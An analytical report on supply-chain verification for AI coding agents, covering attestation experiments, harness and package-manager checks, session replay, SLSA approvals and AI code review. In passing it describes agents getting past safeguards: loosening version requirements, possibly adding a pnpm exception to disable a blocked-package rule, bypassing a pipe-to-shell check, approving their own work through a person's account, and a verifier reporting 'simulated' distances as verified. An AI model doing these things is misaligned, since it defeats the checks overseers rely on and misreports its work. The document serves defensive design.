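| No added signal | 384 | 0 |
| Bill of materials | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Channel declaration | 192 | 2 |
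| Signed release, wrong issuer | 192 | 1 |
| Attestation, wrong issuer | 192 | 0 |
| All four signals, valid | 192 | 0 |
| Project's own metadata conflicts | 192 | 1 |

That makes 9 of 1,920 trials, or 0.5%. No agent ran a verification command, so these nine only looked at a file. Three of the nine never reached the install step.

Adding signals had no measurable effect. Agents opened a signal in 8 of the 1,344 trials with added signals and in none of the 384 without. Shan's test gave p = 0.50, so chance alone would often produce such a difference, though with so few positive trials the test could have missed a small effect. It is much clearer that agents rarely open signals, doing so in about 1% of trials at most. The copies with a wrong issuer did not show whether agents can recognise a forgery, because no agent got far enough for the wrong issuer to be visible.

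Even the nine may overstate the agents' caution. At least seven involved faasm, which lacks the usual Python packaging files, so an agent has to search for installation instructions and might open an attestation in the process.

The approval step didn't help either. Agents opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials with it and 6 of 960 without it.

Skipping the check was partly excusable. The user had already given the agents the project's folder, and the signature covered a separate archive of the source. A developer might well have skipped the check too, though Shan didn't test any people. In an earlier sample of 30 research projects, Shan found two with signed releases and one with an attestation, so an agent that looked for either would usually find nothing.

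### Did the more expensive models do better?

Shan added a smaller test of three frontier models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Cost per trial | Trials | Agent opened a signal in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | No charge | 1,200 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.01 | 360 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.10 | 360 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.05 | 72 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.07 | 72 | 0 |
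| Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | 50 | 0 |

Shan concludes that "price did not buy verification", and no model verified anything at any price. But the table doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 is less careful than Claude Sonnet 5. The frontier models were tested only on the copies with no added signal and the copies with all four, and Sonnet 5 also opened nothing in 108 trials on those copies. Fable 5 had only 50 trials because the experiment reached its $100 spending limit, so its true rate of opening signals could be as high as 7%. In the main experiment, only the most expensive model opened any signals in time.

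### Would an instruction to verify have changed the result?

Shan used one fixed prompt per harness and didn't test an explicit instruction. The closest evidence is *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, in which Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents projects whose setup files pointed to packages with a wrong name, an untrusted source or a known vulnerability.

Instructions worked well, but only for the problem they named. Prompts about untrusted sources raised detection of one such source from 0% to 93% across three OpenAI models, but the agents still installed a vulnerable version every time. When Bagmar and Saraf instead told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused the vulnerable version in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction.

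So an instruction to verify attestations would probably have made many of Shan's agents try. It is less clear whether they would have succeeded, because an agent needs a suitable tool and Shan doesn't say whether the containers had one. An agent also needs to know which signer to expect. In Shan's copies, the list of accepted signing keys was part of the project, so an attacker who could replace the software could have replaced the list too. A company that wants its agents to verify packages should therefore tell them separately which publisher to expect.

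Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, warned about a vulnerable version in 28 of 30 runs, but each time only after installing the package. With fault C, a warning then is still useful because the company can change the version before the release, but it is too late to stop malware that runs during installation.

### Does the check belong in the harness?

Shan's main recommendation is to build verification into the harness, the program that runs the agent, because neither the models nor the approval step provided it. The experiment doesn't test this recommendation, since neither harness included a verification step. Shan leaves measuring a harness with one to future work.

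Bagmar and Saraf provide some support with a check of about 400 lines for Claude Code, which examines each pip installation command before it runs and can block it. The check caught the problem in 10 of 11 scenarios, including the vulnerable version that every agent had installed. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by the company Bloom Security that agents install up to about 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. At that rate, the check would cause about two false alarms a month. However, Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the scenarios they had designed it for, and it doesn't examine attestations.

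A check on commands also has to recognise every way of installing something. Their check doesn't cover uv, another Python package manager, when it installs from a project's own files. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a similar check that stops an agent from piping a downloaded script straight into the shell. The agent can get past it by saving the script and running it with a second command.

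The package manager is often a better place for the check than the harness, since it has the final list of packages, including the indirect ones, and people and build services use it too. It can also verify the exact files it is about to install. *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, the description of a separate checking tool for Python, warns that pip may select slightly different packages after the tool has finished. Shan is right that the check shouldn't rely on the model to start it, but that doesn't mean every harness needs its own check.

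### What package managers already check

Some package managers run checks without the agent's help, such as comparing each download with the digest in the lockfile. But when Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, most of them had no lockfile that would detect tampering unless the user changed the default settings. Just two of the 25 checked every download.

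Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching digest can't show that the file was right in the first place. Similarly, a registry's own signature shows that the download matches the upload, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

Attestations could fill part of this gap, but publishing them is much more automatic than checking them. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) announced that PyPI's official publishing workflow would produce them by default for projects that upload through a recognised build service. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* says that Python's standard lockfile can record the expected publisher, but neither pip nor uv checks it before installing. The handbook suggests that reviewers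 look for changes in the lockfile's diff, but the developers in Gamage and colleagues' study found lockfiles too long to read. npm can verify attestations, but npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a separate command for this, which users run on packages they have already downloaded.

PyPI made attestations easier to find in November 2026, and the site now also displays warnings about provenance (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*). This should help people who read a package's PyPI page before choosing it, but an agent that only runs pip doesn't open that page.

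Recording a plugin's expected version protects users only if the agent compares the files it receives with that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed in September 2026 that four major coding agents recorded the version but did not make the comparison.

### Refusing packages automatically

Refusing every package without an attestation isn't practical yet. At the attestation rates Solarin and colleagues found, probably only one to three of the 52 packages in Vangala and Malik's machine learning example would pass, though popular packages may pass more often.

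pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, can already react to a lost attestation. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, users can turn on a setting that refuses a version if the evidence for its origin is weaker than for earlier releases. A package that never had an attestation still installs.

A branch office could apply the same idea to the reporting service, although it would have to add most of the steps to pip itself:

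1. The installer selects the versions and downloads the files without running any of their code.
2. It compares each digest with the lockfile.
3. For packages that had attestations before, it verifies the new one and compares the builder and repository with the recorded values.
4. If an attestation is missing or a value has changed, it stops and reports the reason.
5. A person investigates and either chooses another version or approves an exception for this one.

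This would stop the release that an agent uploaded from its own workspace, because earlier releases had attestations from BuildCo. It would not have stopped TanStack's malicious packages, whose attestations were genuine. It probably wouldn't have stopped the unauthorised Cline release either, because Cline began publishing attestations only afterwards. pnpm's default one-day wait for new versions is a useful addition, because the Cline release was available for only about eight hours. More package managers are adopting defaults that need no judgement from an agent. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm 12 blocks packages' installation scripts unless the user has allowed them.

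pnpm's rule also blocks some legitimate packages. Another JavaScript package manager, aube, uses the same rule and has had to exempt 12 packages by default, including vite, semver and undici, which are all widely used. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists several harmless reasons for missing evidence. A maintainer may have published one release by hand, for example, or a company's mirror of the registry may have left out the attestations.

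Some of these false alarms could lead an agent to install a vulnerable version. Suppose a maintainer fixes a security flaw in an old version of a package and publishes the fix by hand, without an attestation. The rule blocks the fixed version, so the agent installs the previous release, which has an attestation but also has the flaw. In this case, the safety check causes fault C. To avoid this, the installer should look up known vulnerabilities as well as provenance.

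An agent could also turn the check off. pnpm reads its settings from a file in the project, which an agent can normally edit, and adding an exception takes one line. The agent in fault B loosened a version requirement to get past a conflict, and it could likewise add an exception to get past a blocked package. The company should therefore keep the settings and the list of exceptions somewhere the agent can't change them.

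## Recording what an agent did and who approved it

An attestation from BuildCo starts from a finished commit. By then, an agent may already have loosened the pandas requirement or left openpyxl off the dependency list, and the attestation doesn't record how that happened. Several proposals extend the record back to the agent's session, the account that submitted the change, or the person who approved it. Few of these records would reveal a fault on their own, but they are more useful once the company has found one and needs to find others that came from the same agent, model version or instruction.

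### Replaying a five-step session

Coding agents usually keep a log of each session, with every edit, command and output. Martin Monperrus has proposed two tests for such a log, modelled on reproducible builds. The edit test repeats the agent's edits on the commit from just before the session, and the result must match the committed files exactly. The command test reruns the agent's commands in the same folder, and every output must match the log byte for byte. Neither test calls the model again, since the same prompt could produce different code.

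Here is a made-up session in which an agent adds the Excel report. Somebody replays it on a fresh machine a month later:

| Step | Agent's action | Result in the log | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits report.py to add the export | New version of the file | Same |
| 2 | Installs openpyxl | Installed version 3.1.5 | Installed a newer version |
| 3 | Downloads the day's exchange rate | 1.17 | 1.14 |
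| 4 | Edits report.py to convert the totals | New version of the file | Same |
| 5 | Creates a report | April report, created 9 May | April report, created 9 June |

The session passes the edit test, because steps 1 and 4 produce the committed report.py. It fails the command test at all three commands. A new release of openpyxl breaks step 2, network access breaks step 3 and the date breaks step 5. Each can be fixed, for example by requesting an exact version, saving the exchange rate or setting the clock back to 9 May. But even an agent that only ran its tests would usually fail a strict byte comparison, because the Python testing tool pytest ends its output with the time the tests took.

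The edit test repeats only the edits that the agent made with its editing tools, so if the agent also ran a formatter that changed report.py, the test fails even though the log is complete. A pass also doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code. Monperrus suggests that replaying can expose a log that somebody made up afterwards, but a careful forger could start from the finished diff and write a log whose edits produce it. A log that the harness signs during the session would be better evidence.

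### How often sessions replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried to replay 94 sessions in which an agent worked on bugs in Python projects, and succeeded with 70 (74%). They made the test easier by cutting off the network and masking timestamps, durations, temporary paths and similar values. They were stricter than Monperrus in one respect, also comparing the set of changed files after each command. In the failed replays, the median first mismatch was at step 17. The causes included random tokens, the order of hashed items, and output from Git's stash command.

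Sessions in this experiment averaged about 61 steps. If every step were equally likely to cause a mismatch, a 74% success rate would mean that roughly one step in 200 caused one. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of 300-step sessions would replay without a mismatch.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reran 100 actions three times each and got the same result every time, but under very controlled conditions. The agents only had to find the right files, in a read-only sandbox with a fixed time zone, language setting and output order. The paper also tested single actions, not whole sessions.

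Ordinary sessions install packages and use an open network, so they would probably do much worse than 74% on the strict test. Researchers who replay such sessions tend to use a looser test. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), an agent compares each new output with the recorded one and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. *ShutdownMod* (2026) replays 50 Claude Code sessions from saved versions of developers' projects, and acknowledges that this doesn't restore the original environment byte for byte.

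### Why a replay repeats the mistake

The five-step session contains fault A because the agent never added openpyxl to requirements.txt. A replay won't expose the fault, because step 2 installs openpyxl again and the export at step 5 works. A clean-environment run would catch it because it leaves out step 2. A replay on a fresh machine catches a missing package only if an earlier session installed it.

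The more closely a replay restores the original conditions, the more closely it repeats the error. With fault B, a later replay could differ from the original run, as a later rebuild could, but anyone trying to make it match would restore pandas 2.3.3 and so remove the difference that could reveal the fault.

This suits a developer looking for the cause of a known fault, who can stop at any step, inspect the files and try something else from there. Shen and colleagues restored intermediate states from 47 failed sessions, let the agent continue many times from each, and measured how often it succeeded. If half the continuations succeed from step 8 and none from step 9, the agent lost its chance of success at step 9.

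The researchers also had four OpenAI models read the logs and name the first mistake. At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at all. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, though that count is a little unfair to the models because the researchers had confirmed the decisive step with large samples in only 13 of the 47 sessions. A human who labelled some of the same sessions didn't do much better, as the agent's chance of success didn't drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Reading a log seems to be an unreliable way to find where an agent went wrong.

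Replaying takes a lot of computation, though. Shen et al. needed an average of 331 continuations per session. He et al. used eight from each point they tested, and could not reliably distinguish the effect of any of the 190 steps from chance. The method also needs a test that separates success from failure, and for latent damage nobody has one until someone notices the damage.

### SLSA's record of the source

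SLSA's *Source* track covers how a change gets into the official source. It has four levels of its own:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its source in a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | The system preserves the history and records when each change happened, who made it and which rules applied |
| 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches, such as requiring tests to pass |
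| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch |

The system has to make the record when the change happens and attribute the change to a logged-in account. This is much stronger evidence than the author's name in a Git commit, which anyone can type.

An agent can't count as one of the two trusted people, because both have to be human. If an agent submits a change from its own account, two people have to review it. If a developer submits the agent's work, the developer counts as one of the two, and one other person has to review it. SLSA also warns about people who control both a robot account and their own. A developer who starts an agent and then approves its pull request is in this position, even without bad intent. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing or requiring more human reviews.

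An organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies, from two-person review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Coding agents fit the definition of a trusted robot poorly, because whoever writes the prompt largely decides what the agent does. SLSA's own list of threats recommends two-person review even for changes by robots.

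None of this measures the quality of a review. Under the standard, reviewers should at least consider security and must approve the final version of a change, but they don't have to show that they understood it. Two people could approve the line "pandas>=2.3" in fault B after a glance, and the change would still meet Level 4. SLSA also explicitly excludes changes that someone has designed to look harmless.

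The track also has gaps for tracing an agent's work. It doesn't require the system to record a model version or a prompt, and each hosting system chooses the format of the detailed record. Its guarantees don't cover changes made before the project adopted it. SLSA does describe preserving the discussion around a change and linking it to the commit as an optional practice. If developers paste their instructions to agents into that discussion, people can search for them later.

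### Why a "co-authored-by" line is only text

Many coding tools add a credit line such as "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to the end of the commit message. Git doesn't check whether the line is true, so people can add it to code they wrote themselves or delete it from an agent's work.

In 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, added the Copilot line to commits even when the developer had turned the AI features off. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the change in the default setting to 16 April. Microsoft reversed it in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Anyone who searches for Copilot's work from those weeks will therefore also find commits that Copilot had nothing to do with.

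The line in the commit message can be wrong even if the commit is signed, because the signature shows only that the holder of a key signed the commit, including its message.

A commit message would be more useful if it identified the agent more specifically. According to Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, the Linux kernel project uses an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. The project forbids agents from adding "Signed-off-by", because only people can legally certify that they have the right to contribute the code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that git blame, the usual command for tracing a line of code, can't distinguish a person's change from an AI's. Cursor has proposed Agent Trace, an open format for recording which changes came from AI.

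### Signed records of the agent and its approvals

In July 2026, the TODO Group, a community for the offices that manage open source software in organisations, described an experimental tool called OpenFab. It records more about the agent than Git or SLSA requires:

1. A person describes the change in ordinary language. OpenFab turns this into a specification with criteria that a program can check.
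2. OpenFab writes or edits the code and runs the checks.
3. If they pass, it produces a signed record of how it made the change. This includes an AI bill of materials, which is meant to cover details such as the model and its instructions.
4. A set number of people, for instance two out of five, must approve the change before it enters the project. Nobody can merge their own work alone, and the approvals become part of the evidence.

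The agent's standing instructions are in the file openfab-agent.md, which has its own version history. The signed record can move with the code, so the company can still check it after switching to another hosting service.

Signing a record doesn't correct errors already in it. OpenFab also writes its own acceptance criteria, so if it misses the rule about refunds, the criteria may contain the same mistake as the code, much like the agents' own tests in FeatureArc. The two approvals count the same whether they were careful or hurried. The TODO Group reports no measurements, so it is unclear whether the approvals catch any mistakes.

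### Approvals that lapse when the code changes

An agent may add another commit to a change after a reviewer has approved it. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, handles this. Each approval can be used only once and names the approver, the permitted action, the environment and one exact commit. Before acting on an approval, the system checks that this commit is still the latest. If it isn't, the approval and the test results for that commit are no longer valid.

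In one case, a version had passed its tests, but a review led to a new commit at 14:59, so the system discarded the old approval and evidence. At 15:56, the reviewing agent found that the checks on the replacement still referred to an earlier state, and it stopped instead of reusing them. The system had earlier ignored a reply that contained the approval phrase along with extra text, and waited two hours for a reply containing only that phrase.

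Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from July 2026. Five pull requests had reached the stage where a test release needed approval for an exact commit; three went ahead and two stopped. The paper covers one incident at one company, and everyone who wrote it works there. A new commit can also still arrive between the check and the action.

A bigger weakness is that MewDesign's agents write through a person's GitHub account, so GitHub's records don't show whether a comment came from the agent or the person. If that account can also approve work, an agent could in principle approve its own. Giving agents separate accounts without approval rights would fix this.

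SLSA's Level 4 requires approval of the final version. MewDesign's system also limits each approval to a single use in a named environment and makes test results expire. It would catch fault B if the agent loosened the pandas requirement after the review, but not if the approved commit already contained the loosened requirement. When pandas 3 comes out, the commit stays the same, so the approval remains valid. A contaminated cache doesn't change the commit either, so fault D wouldn't cancel an approval.

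Exact approvals are also awkward in projects that combine several approved changes before merging them. The combination has a new commit identifier that nobody could have approved in advance. SLSA requires the system to attest that the combination contains only the approved changes, applied in order, but changes that work separately can still fail when combined.

### Finding the agent's other mistakes

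Suppose the company traces fault B to a standing instruction that told the agent to widen version requirements whenever packages conflict. Other projects may have the same fault. How quickly the company can find them depends on what it recorded:

| Record | Search by agent | Search by model version | Search by instruction | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Co-authored-by" line | Yes, if present and true | Sometimes | No | Search the commit messages |
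| "Assisted-by" line | Yes, if present and true | Yes, if present and true | No | Search the commit messages |
| SLSA source record | Only if the agent has its own account | Not required | Not required | Look up the account on each hosting system |
| Session logs linked to commits | Yes | Usually | Yes | Collect and search the logs |
| OpenFab's signed record | Yes | Yes, if recorded | Yes, for the versioned instructions | Search the records |
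| MewDesign's approvals | No | No | No | Look up each commit's approval |

Searching commit messages takes seconds but finds only the commits that were labelled. Session logs contain far more information, but they are slow to search if they are spread over developers' laptops, and the developers may have deleted them. Somebody also has to link each log to its commits. *Between the Commits* (2026) contrasts two public collections. SWE-chat links session transcripts to commits. The much larger AIDev has 932,791 agent pull requests but no transcripts, so nobody could search it for a faulty instruction.

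The easiest improvement is probably to keep standing instructions in a file under version control, as OpenFab does, and to give each agent its own account. The company can then see from the file's history that the bad instruction was in force from, say, 3 March to 20 May. It can list the agent's commits from that period and check the ones that changed a dependency manifest, perhaps in an afternoon. It still needs the logs to find instructions that a developer typed into a single session.

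An even simpler search for fault B needs no record of the agent. A script can go through every manifest's history and list each place where an exact version became a range, whether an agent or a person made the change. But a misread requirement, such as the one about refunds, leaves no pattern in the code for a script to find. To find similar mistakes, the company needs to know which other features the same model built from the same specification, so that somebody can test them with a refund in the data.

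## What each check catches, and what changes with volume

None of the four checks catches all four faults in the reporting service:

| Fault | Clean-environment run | Rebuilding | Provenance attestation | Comparing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: undeclared package | Yes, if it runs the Excel export | Usually not | No | Only across the whole machine |
| B: loosened version | Only if it tests refunds | Only late, with pandas bundled | A hint at most | Visible, but looks normal |
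| C: vulnerable version | No | No | No, but helps trace releases | Visible, but needs a lookup |
| D: contaminated cache | Only if it tests the published package | Yes, with a separate cache | No, though Level 3 should prevent it | Only between releases |

Rebuilding and attestations test whether the build followed the stated process. In faults A, B and C, the agent's mistake is already in the source, so a build that follows the process perfectly still includes it. Only fault D is introduced after the source is finished.

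Running the program in a clean environment can expose a mistake in the source if a test uses the faulty function, and comparing files can expose one if the reviewer knows what to look for. All four checks can miss the misread refund requirement, because the program installs, runs and rebuilds without trouble and the diff looks reasonable.

A company that worries mostly about its own agents' mistakes should probably start with clean-environment runs and vulnerability lookups. Attestations and rebuilding are more useful against attackers and against agents that can write to the build system.

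### How much code agents write

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company submitted on 26 October to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the 90% figure the next day, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes more detail from an amended version of the filing.

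According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The article also reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Going from 8 to 45 in one quarter would be extraordinary, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the 8 describes a typical engineer and the 45 is an average, which a few people running very large numbers of agents could pull up.

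Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But quantity matters a lot for checking, because somebody or something has to check useless code too.

Most companies are far below these numbers, since Anthropic makes the agent and its staff can use new models before anyone else. But the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code.

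### Three false alarms for every real one

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a day and 2% of them contain latent damage. An automatic check catches 90% of the damaged changes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Each day it flags 18 of the 20 damaged changes and 49 of the 980 good ones, so only 27% of its alarms are real.

Now multiply the volume by 45. The last two rows assume that a person needs 10 minutes to look into an alarm and works eight hours a day, while a machine needs 5 minutes to rebuild a change and runs day and night:

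| | 1,000 changes a day | 45,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged changes | 20 | 900 |
| Caught | 18 | 810 |
| Missed | 2 | 90 |
| False alarms | 49 | 2,205 |
| People needed to look into all alarms | 1.4 | 63 |
| Machines needed to rebuild every change | 3.5 | 156 |

Both loads grow by the same factor, but machines are easier to add than people. At 10 cents per machine-hour, the rebuilds would cost $375 a day, and the company could rent the machines the same day. It could also save most of the machine time by rebuilding only what it releases. Finding another 60 or so people who understand the code would take months.

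Rebuilding still takes human work if it produces false alarms. If 1% of the 45,000 rebuilds differed for harmless reasons and each took half an hour to investigate, that would keep 28 people busy. Removing timestamps and pinning build tools is tedious, but it makes rebuilding practical at this volume.

Alarms become less trustworthy as agents improve. If only 0.2% of a day's 1,000 changes were damaged, the same check would catch 1.8 of them on average and raise about 50 false alarms, so only one alarm in 29 would be real. The company would be better off because far less damage would get through, but its reviewers would have good reason to stop reading carefully.

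Giving an AI reviewer more detailed instructions can increase false alarms instead of reducing them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

Asking for proof seems more promising. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, says that the company's reviewing agents have to write a proof that each finding is valid. As confidence in the findings grew, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but Clinton doesn't say how many of the comments were right. In the invented example, a proof requirement that removed nine in ten false alarms and no real ones would raise the share of alarms that are real from 27% to 79%.

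Even if a check raised no false alarms, the larger company would still have 810 real alarms a day, enough work for 17 people. At that volume, agents have to do most of the repairs as well, and people have to choose what to review. Anthropic sorts its code by risk. In some codebases, people must approve every change. In others, agents can approve changes, and people review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes.

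Clinton cites the software company Intercom as evidence that automatic approval can work. Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. This is encouraging, but downtime is a poor measure of latent damage. The reporting service in fault B, for example, reports too much revenue without ever going down.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

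Adding a second check seems like an easy way to catch more. If each check misses 10% of damaged changes, one might expect the two together to miss 1%. That is correct only if they fail independently. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses a fault *that the first has already missed*:

| How often the second check misses what the first missed | Missed by both | Missed per day, out of 900 |
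|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 100% (same blind spots) | 10% | 90 |

In the last case, the second check adds nothing except cost and false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is close to this last case. Two models from the same family have similar training and therefore similar blind spots. A reviewer without a specification also has only the code to judge from. If the reporting service's total includes refunded sales and nothing in the code mentions refunds, the reviewer has no contradiction to find.

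Experimental results are more mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Claude reviewed them in a new session and found 56 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models together found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

Using a different model helped, but less than it would have if the two models' misses had been independent. In that case, we would expect them to have found about 96 errors together. Some of the gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where no review failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance.

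These numbers are fairly uncertain. A program decided which comments matched which errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best round. Claude scored best on code, where its comments were more often right, but the other companies' models did better on the tutorials.

Starting a new session is an easier way to make a review more independent, since the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that led to the mistake. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models failed, at an average rate of 64.5%, to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the text appeared to be someone else's. But when Song excluded a set of reviews of doubtful origin from the later experiment, reviewing in a new session scored only 1.5 percentage points higher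 than reviewing in the same session, and chance could explain the difference.

### When a reviewer makes the code worse

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured whether review improves the finished program. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming puzzles of medium or high difficulty. A second call to the same model or the other one then read the draft and wrote the final version, without being able to run anything. Hidden tests decided whether the program worked:

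| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own failures, so having a model review its own work can help. But when it reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 working programs. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. Both companies have since released newer models, so the advice to have Claude review GPT-5.5's work is probably out of date, but a weaker reviewer can still damage a stronger model's work.

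The reviewers could do this damage because they rewrote the program themselves. A reviewer that can only comment can't break anything directly, although the agent that reads the comments might follow bad advice.

Anthropic uses several reviewing agents, each with a narrow task. Their different tasks and background information should reduce shared blind spots, but if the agents all run on Claude, as seems likely, they could all misunderstand the same thing. Clinton's claim that they "do not share biases and blindspots" is therefore probably too strong. In Anthropic's own test, automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. That is still a useful result, because those bugs had already got past skilled engineers.

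AI reviewers have one clear advantage in catching latent damage, which is that they can read code outside the diff without tiring. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a review of a change to TrueNAS, a storage system, that found an older bug in neighbouring code. The bug silently erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Anthropic sells this reviewer and chose the example, so it shows that the tool can find such bugs but not how often it does.

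### Evidence that the agents ignored

A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were research questions, not programming. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

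The mistakes usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The study also judged which kinds of control could have reached each one:

| Control | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Fixed rules for the task, set at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real files or websites | 43% |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% |
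| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These percentages are judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Claude did the judging, so it isn't very surprising that an independent judge ranked first. The finding about ignored evidence is more solid because each label refers to a specific log step that readers can look up.

A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agents to their state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because agents in the other runs would have followed the same bad plan again. If a check on the reporting service raises an alarm, the check is therefore worth running again after the repair.

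Pang and colleagues make a similar point about deployment. When an agent asks a server to install a new version, the server's acceptance of the request doesn't show that the new version is running. MewDesign therefore requires evidence from a different source, such as the identity of the running program and a test of something users can see. An agent can provide this evidence with little effort if it checks the running system rather than another agent's report.

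### What the checks cost

Some checks are cheap enough to run on every change, while others take so much human work that a company has to ration them:

| Check | Machine work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability lookup | Very little | Approve a different version |
| Verifying an attestation | Very little | Set the expected values and investigate changes |
| Comparing files | Little | Read the list, unless a script can judge it |
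| Clean-environment run | One installation and test run | Write tests that cover the right functions |
| Rebuilding | At least one full build | Make builds repeatable and investigate mismatches |
| AI review | One or more model calls | Judge the findings |

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a review added 12 to 25 cents and 29 to 74 seconds per puzzle. For 45,000 changes, that would be roughly $5,500 to $11,400 a day, and a real change takes more reading than a one-file puzzle. A company should at least find out whether a better writer would be cheaper than a reviewer. GPT-5.5's drafts with a review by Claude cost 44 cents per puzzle and worked 89.7% of the time, while Claude alone cost 23 cents and worked 91.4% of the time.

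It makes sense to run the least demanding checks first, on every change, and keep the more demanding ones for changes where an error would do the most harm. Clinton expects Anthropic's total cost for automatic review to rise with the volume of code and the cost per review to fall. The human effort these checks need is less likely to fall on its own. Clean-environment runs need good tests, and agents that write their own tests tend to repeat their misunderstandings in them.

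### Waiting before installing a new release

Another option is to wait a day so that other people can find the problem first. This works well against malware like TanStack's and needs almost no machine time or judgement.

The same wait also delays security fixes. With a seven-day rule, the office keeps running a version with a publicly known flaw for a week after the fix comes out, while attackers know what to look for. The installer could skip the wait whenever a vulnerability database lists the installed version as flawed and the new one as fixed. It shouldn't rely on the release notes, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" there too.

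Waiting also works only if somebody is looking for faults in the meantime. If only users would notice a fault and they all wait seven days, they will discover it seven days later. This will probably happen with the reporting service's wrong tax rates, since no security company is looking for them.

To check the new release, the company could have one branch office install it first and run it alongside the old one on the same sales records. Any difference between the two summaries would need an explanation. Faults B and D would make the totals differ, as long as the records include refunds and taxed sales. Fault A would stay hidden until the end of the month unless the office also requested the monthly report. The comparison wouldn't reveal fault C.

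Delaying changes to check them is harder inside a company whose agents make 45,000 changes a day. If the company holds each day's changes for a day, the agents must either stop or build on unchecked changes, and errors in the new work carry over into whatever comes next. A short wait before a release is manageable, but a wait before every change would lose much of the speed the company is paying for.

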